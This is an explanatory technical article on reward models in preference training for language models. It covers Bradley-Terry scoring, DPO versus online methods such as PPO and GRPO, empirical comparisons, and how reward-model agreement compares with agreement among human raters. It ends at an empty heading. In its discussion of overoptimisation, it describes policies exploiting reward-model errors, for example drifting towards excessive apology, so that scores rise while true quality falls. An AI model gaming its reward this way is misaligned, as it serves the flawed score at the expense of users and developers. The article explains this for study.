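# When reward models are reliable enough for online reinforcement learning from human feedback

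## What changes when preference training moves online?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements about which of several answers is better. Developers first train the model on a very large corpus of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They then usually fine-tune it on example answers written by people. Preference training comes next, and part of its appeal is that comparisons between answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

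In offline preference training, developers collect a set of compared answers once and train the model on that fixed set. In online training, the model generates new answers as it trains, and a second model, the reward model, scores them in place of a person. Both forms rely on data consisting of a prompt, some answers and somebody's choice between them.

### From a choice to a score

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a delayed assignment. One answer recommends a polite acknowledgement and supplies a short draft with an apology and a new deadline. The other begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." A rater prefers the first. The record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not how much better the chosen one was, or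 why.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human preferences to train InstructGPT, whose recipe became standard. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ to the difference between their scores:

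$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only differences matter, as Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, stresses: add the same constant to every score and no prediction changes. (Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.)

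Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from random utility, an older idea in the study of choice. Each answer has a fixed score, the rater perceives that score plus some random noise, and the rater picks the answer with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the sigmoid. Because the model has only one score per answer, it assumes that raters share an opinion and treats their disagreement as noise around it. It therefore can't distinguish two people with firm and opposite tastes from two people who can't decide.

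The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. Training minimises, over all the recorded pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the model puts the chosen answer two points ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it puts the chosen answer two points behind, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes dominate the training signal. Overfitting comes quickly. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all their pairs into one dataset made the model overfit in a single pass, and they got round this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

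The trained reward model scores any text, including answers unlike those the raters compared. Online training depends on this ability, but the loss above does not guarantee that the scores for such answers are meaningful.

### One objective and two ways to pursue it

The language model in training is called the policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning: a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model as it stood when preference training began. The standard objective is expected reward minus beta times KL divergence from the reference policy:

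$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ over answers that the policy generates. If the policy has become 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy to give some answer, the log ratio for that answer is 2, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.2 points from the reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that a smaller one leaves the optimiser freer to increase reward. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is there to keep the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and to prevent the policy from producing only a handful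 of high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal policy's probability for each answer is the reference policy's probability multiplied by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to other answers by 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The effect is the same if the extra point is a reward model error.

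Nobody can compute this solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known offline method, avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Put what remains into the reward model's loss, with the trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$, and the result is the DPO loss:

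$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

This loss has the same form as the reward model's, with a scaled log ratio in place of the score. At the first step the policy equals the reference policy, so both log ratios are zero and every pair has the same loss. Training then widens the gap between the log ratios of chosen and rejected answers, giving the most weight to the pairs that the log ratios order wrongly. The policy generates no answers during training, and the method needs no separate reward model.

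Policy-gradient methods take the other route and work on fresh samples. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of answers that beat some baseline and lowers the probability of the rest. The main algorithms differ mostly in the baseline:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward and uses its prediction as the baseline, and it clips the objective so that an update gains nothing by moving a token's probability beyond a set fraction of its old value.
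- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the others.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also samples a group, subtracts the group's average score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping.

GRPO and RLOO are closely related. Lambert shows that, without GRPO's division step, an answer's score minus the baseline is the same in both, up to a constant factor that depends only on the size of the group. Researchers disagree about how complex the algorithm needs to be. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that even plain REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across its datasets and base models. The choice between these algorithms is secondary to the reliability of the reward model, because all of them use its scores on answers that no person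 has read. For example, InstructGPT's PPO stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

### Between fixed pairs and fresh samples

Developers have several options between DPO on an old dataset and PPO on new samples. Knowing where the answers and labels come from is enough to tell these options apart.

| Method | Who generates the answers | Who labels them |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Another model, or an earlier version of this one, before training | Usually people, once |
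| Best-of-n | The reference policy, at the moment of use | The reward model picks one; no training follows |
| Rejection sampling | The policy, in a large batch | The reward model picks the best, and the policy learns to imitate them |
| Online DPO | The current policy, or a recent copy | The reward model picks a winner and a loser |
| PPO, RLOO, GRPO | The current policy, or a very recent copy | The reward model scores every answer |
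| Repeated rounds | The latest policy, once per round | People, whose choices then train a new reward model |

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a reward model. It samples $n$ answers to a prompt, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. With $n = 1$ this is the reference policy, and larger values make the output depend more on the reward model. The policy's weights never change, so a developer can stop using the method at any time, but it requires generating $n$ answers for every one that a user sees. Rejection sampling makes the gain permanent by selecting answers the same way and then fine-tuning the policy on them as if people had written them.

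DPO can be used online because its loss can be computed on preference pairs from any source. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of settings between offline and fully online training. One copy of the model generates answers while another trains, and the generating copy receives the new weights every $s$ training steps. Training is fully online at $s = 1$ and offline at $s = \infty$, and the paper also tested values of 5, 10 and 100. For open-ended instructions, a reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the answers, and the highest and lowest scorers for each prompt became the chosen and rejected pair. A practical advantage of larger $s$ is that the answers for a whole interval can be generated in parallel. Updating the generating copy much less often than every step worked about as well as fully online training,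 and both did much better than offline training.

Their set-up also separates the age of the answers from the source of the labels, which the word "offline" tends to conflate. The reward model supplied the labels at every setting, including the offline one, and only the age of the answers varied. A developer who trains offline on pairs labelled by a reward model has therefore already accepted that model's errors, although they are limited in number and somebody could still check the labels by hand.

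Repeated rounds with new human labels fit awkwardly at the end of the scale. They are online because the answers come from the latest policy, but people judge those answers. This is the only arrangement in the table in which raters regularly see how the policy has changed. However, labels cost money and take time to collect, and the policy changes faster than raters can judge its answers. Ouyang and colleagues say that developers can indefinitely repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons on the current best policy, training a new reward model, and training a new policy. But they add that most of their own comparison data came from models before the PPO stage, with only some from PPO policies.

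### The decision

In the example of the student and the professor, suppose the raters tended to prefer politer drafts, and the reward model has learned, roughly, that apologies are good. Offline training moves the policy towards the drafts in the dataset that raters chose. In online training, the policy will at some point produce a draft with two apologies, and then one with four. No rater ever compared drafts like these. If the reward model keeps adding points for each apology, the update makes excessive apology more likely, the next batch of samples contains more of it, and the cycle continues.

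The example is invented, but the mechanism is general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes how online training keeps querying the reward model on answers it has not seen. Some of these fall outside the range of its training data, where it may give high scores to poor answers. Selecting for high scores therefore favours overrated answers as well as good ones. Past some point, the reward model's score can keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in best-of-n sampling as well as in reinforcement learning, so keeping the policy's weights fixed does not in itself prevent it.

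Staying offline with DPO does not avoid relying on a reward model, so it is not clearly the more cautious choice. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* emphasises that DPO is at its core a way of learning a reward model, whose score is the scaled log ratio $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$. Like an explicit reward model, this implicit one has to generalise from the compared pairs to everything else the policy might generate, and its mistakes are mistakes in the policy itself.

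Rafailov and colleagues (2024) give a small example of how poorly fixed pairs can constrain the probability of other answers. A prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains two comparisons between the first and the second, with opposite results. The DPO loss is then at its minimum for any policy that treats those two answers equally. That includes a policy that gives each of them half the probability and one that gives nearly all of it to the third answer, which no rater saw. A real language model can't set the probability of every answer independently, so this is a worst case. Still, when the researchers trained a small network on a single preference, DPO and two related methods all shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

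Implicit reward models generalised less well than explicit ones in two studies. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same six language models, on the same pairs, with the same loss. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the explicit models ordered 75.2% correctly and the implicit ones 64.6%. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, accuracy fell to 66.5% for the explicit models and 60.2% for the implicit ones. They think the implicit models did worse because their scores depend on the particular tokens in an answer, so raising the score of one wording can fail to raise, or can even lower, the score of another with the same meaning. In a simple test with a few hand-written answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement, explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while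 implicit ones ranked about 2% correctly. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, also found that the implicit model fits its training data about as well as an explicit one but generalises less well.

That favours explicit reward models, but not in every setting. In the same experiments by Razin and colleagues, when models trained on general chat data were tested on pairs about mathematics and code, the implicit ones were more accurate, at 72.0% to 62.1%. When the training data consisted of mathematics, both kinds scored about 97% on held-out problems but about 51%, close to chance, on general chat and code. A reward model's accuracy on one set of answers can be almost useless for predicting its accuracy on another.

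Both offline and online training have reward error. In offline training, a fixed set of preference pairs determines the errors, and the policy learns them without searching for new answers that exploit them. Online training keeps generating answers and updating the policy on their scores, which can correct bad behavior that the fixed pairs didn't cover but can also reinforce whatever the reward model overrates. A developer considering the switch to online training needs to know how well the explicit reward model ranks the answers the policy will generate as it trains. Held-out pairs from the original dataset instead test the reward model on answers that the policy will move away from.

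## What does online training gain over fixed preference pairs?

Online training exposes the policy to the reward model's errors, so a developer needs to know how much it is likely to improve the policy. Most controlled comparisons favour online training, but the measured gain ranges from less than one point to about thirty.

### The size of the gain

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared DPO and PPO on identical data. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one copy of Tülu 2 13B, an open model already fine-tuned with supervision, using DPO. They then trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to train another copy with PPO. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher than DPO's on every dataset, but the average gain was only 0.7 points. Compared with DPO, PPO improved coding by 2.9 points and reasoning by 1.3 but lowered truthfulness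 by 2.5. Factual knowledge and instruction following hardly changed.

PPO also had a 2.3-point lead on safety, but almost all of it came from one dataset. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare models, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other. The choice of data mattered far more than the method. DPO's overall average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, while switching to PPO on the best of them, UltraFeedback, raised the average to 62.2.

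PPO and DPO differ in their loss functions as well as in where their answers come from, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of where the answers come from. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same loss for online and offline training. This loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), is a relative of DPO that pulls the gap between the two log ratios towards a fixed target. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of people, relabelled the training pairs and later judged the finished policies. The offline policies trained on the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, a 770-million-parameter preference model was trained on the same pairs and then judged fresh samples.

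The online policies generally did better against a fixed opponent than offline policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their best checkpoints beat the best offline ones on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for chat and harmlessness. Better tuning of the online policies can't explain the lead, because the offline runs covered a range of settings and the online runs used only one.

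Both studies used models that are weak by today's standards. Lanchantin and colleagues used the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found much larger gains on chat. The chat benchmarks below, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use an AI judge (GPT-4 and GPT-4o respectively) to compare the model's answers with a baseline's. Math500 scores are the percentage of problems solved. In the mathematics runs, an answer checker, not a reward model, supplied the rewards.

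| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, generator updated every 100 steps | – | – | 58.9 |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, generator updated every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 | – |
| Fully online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| Fully online GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

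Offline DPO achieved 46% of fully online DPO's improvement on both chat benchmarks, and 56% on Math500.

The contrast with Ivison and colleagues' 0.7 points comes partly from what each study measured. Their average includes factual knowledge, which preference training hardly changed with any method. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, PPO led DPO by 3.4 points. Gains on chat can also come with losses on other skills. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model online on chat prompts alone, its Math500 score dropped from 47.4 to 35.0. An average over many skills would probably have shown a smaller benefit.

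The chat answers also tended to grow longer during online training, because the reward model favours length. The researchers compensated by choosing checkpoints on length-normalised reward, and the AlpacaEval score also adjusts for length. But AlpacaEval's AI judge may share other biases with the reward model, so a 30-point lead probably overstates the improvement users would notice.

### Fresh samples or a different algorithm?

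The table lets us roughly separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of the algorithm. Switching DPO from old samples to fresh ones added 29.9 points on AlpacaEval, 12.2 on Arena-Hard and 5.0 on Math500. Switching from DPO to GRPO, with fresh samples in both cases, changed the same scores by −7.9, +3.9 and −0.6. In this set-up, fresh samples mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The samples could be slightly old, but updating the generator every ten steps was too infrequent to match fully online training on Arena-Hard with this judge.

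Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared a larger set of algorithms in a single codebase. The tests used grade-school math problems (the GSM8K benchmark), not human preferences. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best online method, a version of GRPO, solved 58.0% of the test problems, compared with 49.1% for DPO. But two other versions of GRPO solved only 39.6% and 5.2%, and supervised fine-tuning solved 54.4%. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the best online method did slightly worse than DPO. On MATH, a harder benchmark, all five methods Li compared scored within 0.54 points of one another.

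Li ran no online training on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. The ranking of the offline methods reversed completely between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, with the worst method becoming the best, so online training's nine-point lead may not hold for larger models either.

At least one recent study, however, found that online training did no better than offline DPO. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had two multilingual models write 64 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They paired the best answer with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average, then ran offline DPO on the pairs. In seven languages, an AI judge preferred the larger model's new answers to its old ones in only 54% to 58% of comparisons. Using answers from other models reduced the benefit.

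Lanchantin and colleagues' offline training fell far behind even though their pairs, like Zhang and colleagues', came from the starting policy and were labeled by a reward model. The likely reason is that their policy moved further from where it started. Zhang and colleagues made a single pass over their pairs and trained only a small set of added weights. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs lasted up to 1,500 steps on 1,000 prompts, or about 47 passes. By then the starting policy's answers may look little like the current policy's. If so, fixed pairs become less useful as training proceeds, and the benefit of replacing them depends on how much training the developer plans to do.

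### Answers that the fixed pairs leave out

Fresh answers can help even when the reward model that scores them learned from the same fixed pairs. The most familiar explanation is coverage. Fixed pairs only loosely constrain the probability of other answers, as in Rafailov and colleagues' three-answer example. Even the winning answers can lose probability, because the loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser. Tang and colleagues observed this with IPO, most clearly in the offline runs. In online training, the model samples answers that have become likely, and the reward model scores them.

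Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give coverage a mathematical form. Their coefficient $C$ is small when the sampling policy's answers vary in all the ways that the ideal policy's answers do, and large when some of that variation is rare. In the worst case, a learner restricted to pairs from the starting policy needs on the order of

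$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons to bring its error down to $\varepsilon$. If each new batch comes from the latest policy, a number on the order of

$$C \,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough. For an error of 0.01, the multipliers of $C$ are 10,000 and 4.6, leaving constants aside. The difference is so large because the improvement compounds. The first batch moves the policy closer to the ideal one, its samples then cover the relevant answers better, and the next batch is more informative.

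The proof assumes, however, that labels for the new pairs follow the true preference probabilities. This assumption fits repeated rounds of human labelling, but not online training against a reward model that learned from the original pairs and may be wrong about the answers those pairs left out.

Tang and colleagues tested the coverage explanation by training a new policy offline on every pair that an online run had generated, in shuffled order. The new policy saw all the same answers as the online one, but it did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets and came close to the online result only on the chat data. Shuffling the pairs only lightly did no harm. In another test, they built the pairs from the final online policies, whose answers were much better than those in the original dataset. Training offline on these pairs barely improved on the starting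 model. Generating the pairs from policies close to the starting one did help offline training.

The policy therefore needs to train on an answer when it is reasonably likely to produce that answer, so having good answers somewhere in the dataset is not enough. These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' theory, in which coverage changes as the policy does, but they count against the idea that online training does better merely because it includes a greater variety of answers.

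### Learning to judge before learning to write

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) sets out a puzzle that coverage alone doesn't resolve. The reward model in this set-up learns about preferences only from the fixed pairs, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements. Training a reward model first can therefore lose information about preferences but can't create any. The paper proves that online training and DPO end at the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

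In practice it did make a difference. The researchers trained language models to summarise posts, with policies and reward models that started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same pairs. They used the DPO loss throughout. For the online version they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and made a new pair from the highest and lowest scorers. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policies' win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and this lead stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the data. (Each online run drew a single batch of samples, so by Lanchantin and colleagues' definition it would count as offline training on the policy's own answers.)

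Swamy and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that for many tasks, recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. A reward model might judge summaries fairly well by checking whether they mention the main point, while a policy has to choose the right word at every position. If simple reward functions take fewer examples to learn, the reward model will probably learn a fairly simple one. Online training then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, whereas offline training uses the same comparisons to search among all policies.

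This implies that the gain should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and online training added about one point at most. The second replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written reference summary, and online training added nothing. To judge well on this task, a model has to know the reference, and a model that knows the reference could copy it.

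Some of their other results also fit this explanation. In best-of-n sampling, reward models much smaller than the policy selected answers about as well as reward models as large as the policy. Explicit reward models also ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, in line with the findings of Lin, Razin and their colleagues.

But the two constructed tasks don't settle the question. Two-word summaries leave far fewer possible answers for fixed pairs to miss, so the coverage explanation predicts the same result. And a reward model without access to the reference summary may predict ROUGE-L badly, which would leave online training without a useful signal. Another experiment favours coverage. When all the fixed pairs came from the starting policy, online training from that policy was only about as good as offline DPO, but a further round of sampling, starting from the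 offline DPO policy, still helped.

The two explanations are compatible. Fresh samples contain the policy's current mistakes, but they are of little use unless the reward model has learned something simple and general that lets it detect mistakes that were not in its training pairs.

### When either model is too limited

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the reward model or the policy is misspecified. A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its weights reproduces the true reward, and a policy is misspecified if no setting of its weights reproduces the ideal policy. The paper assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and measures each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. "RLHF" here means training a reward model and then finding the best policy for it.

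| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the ideal policy | RLHF and DPO both find it | DPO finds it, RLHF may not |
| Policy cannot | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either can win |

Online DPO doesn't always help. If only the policy is misspecified, fresh samples can fail to close DPO's gap with RLHF. If the policy and reward model are both misspecified and can represent the same reward functions, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. However, the labels in this version of online DPO follow true preferences, as they do in Kim and colleagues' theory.

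Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is usually harder to learn than a reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, but a policy has to give the right probability to each next token, which depends on the rewards of all the ways the answer might continue. They construct a task with two-token answers in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward at the first token. With $n$ comparisons, an explicit reward model can reach an error of order $k \log d / n$, whereas DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ is large. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, the errors are $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, leaving constants aside, so DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons. This is close to a formal version of Swamy and colleagues' argument. But reaching the smaller error requires a method that is hard to compute. The practical alternative has a guaranteed error that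 falls only as the square root of $k \log d / n$, which is no better than DPO's guarantee when there are enough comparisons.

Small experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, matched the theory's predictions. RLHF beat online DPO when the reward model was perfect and half of the policy's layers were frozen, but lost to it when the reward model was weak and the policy was fully trainable. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also reports that the benefit depends on which model labels the samples. Online DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model did substantially worse with labels from a small fine-tuned language model than with labels from a dedicated reward model of similar size.

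A developer can't look up which cell of the table applies to a real language model. But Shi and colleagues point out that each method is designed to find the best policy for its own reward function, explicit or implicit, so the comparison depends on which reward is better. A developer can roughly check this by having people label some pairs of the current policy's answers and seeing whether the explicit reward model or DPO's implicit reward orders more of them correctly.

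### The case for offline training

Offline DPO takes much less compute, partly because it avoids generating answers during training, which Ivison and colleagues say is usually slow. Generation can take far more resources for AI agents, because one sample may involve a long series of searches. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an offline alternative for research agents. The fine-tuned model attempts each task several times, the two best and two worst attempts form up to four pairs, and DPO trains the model on about 21,000 such pairs.

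Online training also has more ways to go wrong. One of Li's three versions of GRPO failed outright. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the policy's next-token choices became much less varied in every mathematics regime except the offline one, although their measurement could have missed the same change in the offline regime. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that relying too much on the policy's own samples can destabilise training and sharply reduce performance. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the kind of data that helps most changes during training, and some developers begin with answers from other sources before moving to the policy's own. Offline training can also lead to overoptimisation, but its data can't change during the run.

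Fixed pairs can also produce better results than DPO gets from them. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, DPO and a broad family of similar losses can't improve the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference policy was already ideal. They propose an offline loss that avoids this problem and report better win rates than DPO. The DPO loss may therefore cause some of the deficit that researchers attribute to offline training. Li's results are a reason for caution, since none of 19 DPO variants significantly beat the original at 1.5 billion parameters, but Hu and colleagues' loss was not among them.

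The most attractive option for a cautious developer is to refresh the pairs occasionally. Swamy and colleagues got their 10 to 12 points from a single batch of the policy's own samples, and in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. Kim and colleagues show that, in their idealised setting, training can converge in two rounds if the samples are chosen carefully. Each round uses a finite set of pairs, so people can read some of them and correct the reward model's labels before the policy is trained on them.

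Updating the generator only occasionally worked less well on chat, where a reward model supplied the scores. Lanchantin and colleagues found that chat runs were too unstable to use when the generator was updated every 100 steps, and that the large gains came from updating it at least every ten steps. Sampling this often leaves little time for people to check labels, and the labels get worse as the run goes on. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the small preference model agreed with the large one less often as the online policy moved away from the original pairs.

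## How should a reward model's agreement with people be compared with agreement among people?

Suppose a reward model agrees with human raters on 73% of pairs of the current policy's answers. If two raters would agree with each other on 95% of those pairs, the model predicts a rater's choice much less well than another person would, but if they would agree on only 73%, it does about as well. This comparison is easy to get wrong because researchers count agreement in several ways, which can give quite different percentages for the same judgements.

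### Counting agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same answer. Raters who choose at random still agree on some pairs, so researchers often correct for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A$ is raw agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two particular raters and computes $A_e$ from how often each of them uses each label. Fleiss' kappa pools the label frequencies across raters and allows any number of raters. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but also handles missing labels and ordered scales.

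When raters must choose between two answers shown in random order, the agreement expected by chance, $A_e$, is 50%. Kappa is then $2A - 1$, where $A$ is the raw agreement, so 73% agreement is a kappa of 0.46. The correction for chance matters more when some labels are much more common than others. If 90% of answers are safe, two people who each label a random 90% of answers "safe" would be expected to agree on 82% of them, so a raw agreement of 90% is a kappa of only 0.44.

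Letting raters declare a tie also affects how often they agree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that experts agreed on 66% of comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of paired conversations with chatbots. That is lower than the 73% above, but there were three possible labels, and kappa was slightly higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.46.

The rule for counting ties can change raw agreement substantially. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. They pick the same answer on 55 and opposite answers on 15, both call 10 a tie, and only one of them calls a tie on the remaining 20. If "tie" counts as a third label, they agree on 65%. If a coin flip settles every tie, they agree on about 70%. If researchers drop every pair that either rater called a tie, agreement rises to 79%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues,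 2020) used the last rule to compare labellers with researchers. A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so it produces almost no ties, and a fair comparison scores it on the same pairs as the people, under the same rule.

Agreement rates also depend on whether the comparison is with individual raters or a majority vote. Leave-one-out agreement sets one rater aside and compares that rater with the others, either individually or with their majority vote. A majority vote cancels some individual mistakes, so a rater usually agrees with it more often than with any one colleague. Under the simple model in the next part, raters who agree with one another on 73% of pairs would each agree with the majority of three *other* raters on about 79%. If the majority of three includes the rater's own vote, the figure is 86.5%, because the rater is outvoted only when both colleagues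 disagree with them. A reward model that matches an independent majority of three on 79% of pairs is therefore as good as one rater. Comparing its score with the 73% would make it look six points better than a rater, while comparing it with the 86.5% would make it look more than seven points worse.

Mismatched comparisons of this kind are easy to find in recent work, and the better papers warn about them. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models and people rated figures from scientific papers on a ten-point scale. The best model came within one point of the raters' average on 93.4% of figures, while two raters came within one point of each other on only 71.5%. The paper states that these rates measure different things. An average is easier to match than one rater's score, and giving every figure the same overall mean score would have come within a point of the raters'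 average on 87.9% of figures.

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.350 among four people judging generated images, and a kappa of 0.729 between an automatic judge and those people's majority vote. They also report that the judge's kappa was higher than the kappa between any two of the people. A like-for-like comparison would use each person's kappa with the majority vote of the other three, which should be higher than 0.350 but probably still well below 0.729.

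### Why one rater is not a ceiling

It is tempting to treat agreement between raters as the most that a reward model could achieve. A small calculation shows why this is usually wrong. Suppose that every pair has a truly better answer and that each rater independently picks it with probability $q$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad 2A - 1 = (2q-1)^2$$

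An agreement rate of 73% gives $q \approx 0.84$. Now add a reward model that picks the better answer with probability $p$ and whose mistakes are independent of the rater's. It matches a single rater at a rate $M$, where

$$2M - 1 = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

A perfect reward model has $p = 1$ but matches a rater only 84% of the time, because the rater is wrong on the other 16%. A reward model that matches raters 73% of the time has $p = 0.84$, exactly the accuracy of one rater. One that matches them 78% of the time would be right on about 91% of pairs, more often than any of the raters who labeled its training data. This is possible because training on tens of thousands of labels averages out many of the individual raters' mistakes.

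Inter-annotator agreement is therefore a benchmark for the reward model to reach, with room above it.

The formula also shows that a difference in agreement understates the difference in true accuracy. It equals the difference in true accuracy multiplied by $2q - 1$, which is 0.68 here, so a reward model three points behind the raters in agreement is more than four points behind in accuracy.

This model of raters can be checked against data from Stiennon and colleagues, who collected several labels for some of their pairs of summaries. Individual labellers agreed with the researchers on 72% of these pairs, and with one another on 72% of the training data, which implies that each labeller is right with probability $q \approx 0.83$. A majority of three such labellers would be right on 92% of pairs and would agree with a researcher of the same accuracy on 78%, close to the observed 77%.

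Their appendix allows four more checks, since it compares single labellers with one another and with groups of at least three others. If the groups are assumed to have exactly three members, the model's prediction is closest on summaries from a small supervised policy (74.4% predicted, 74.4% observed) and furthest off on those from a larger one (76.9% predicted, 73.1% observed, with a standard error of 2.9 points). The predictions are surprisingly accurate for such a crude model, although assuming larger groups would raise them a little.

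### What the published figures show

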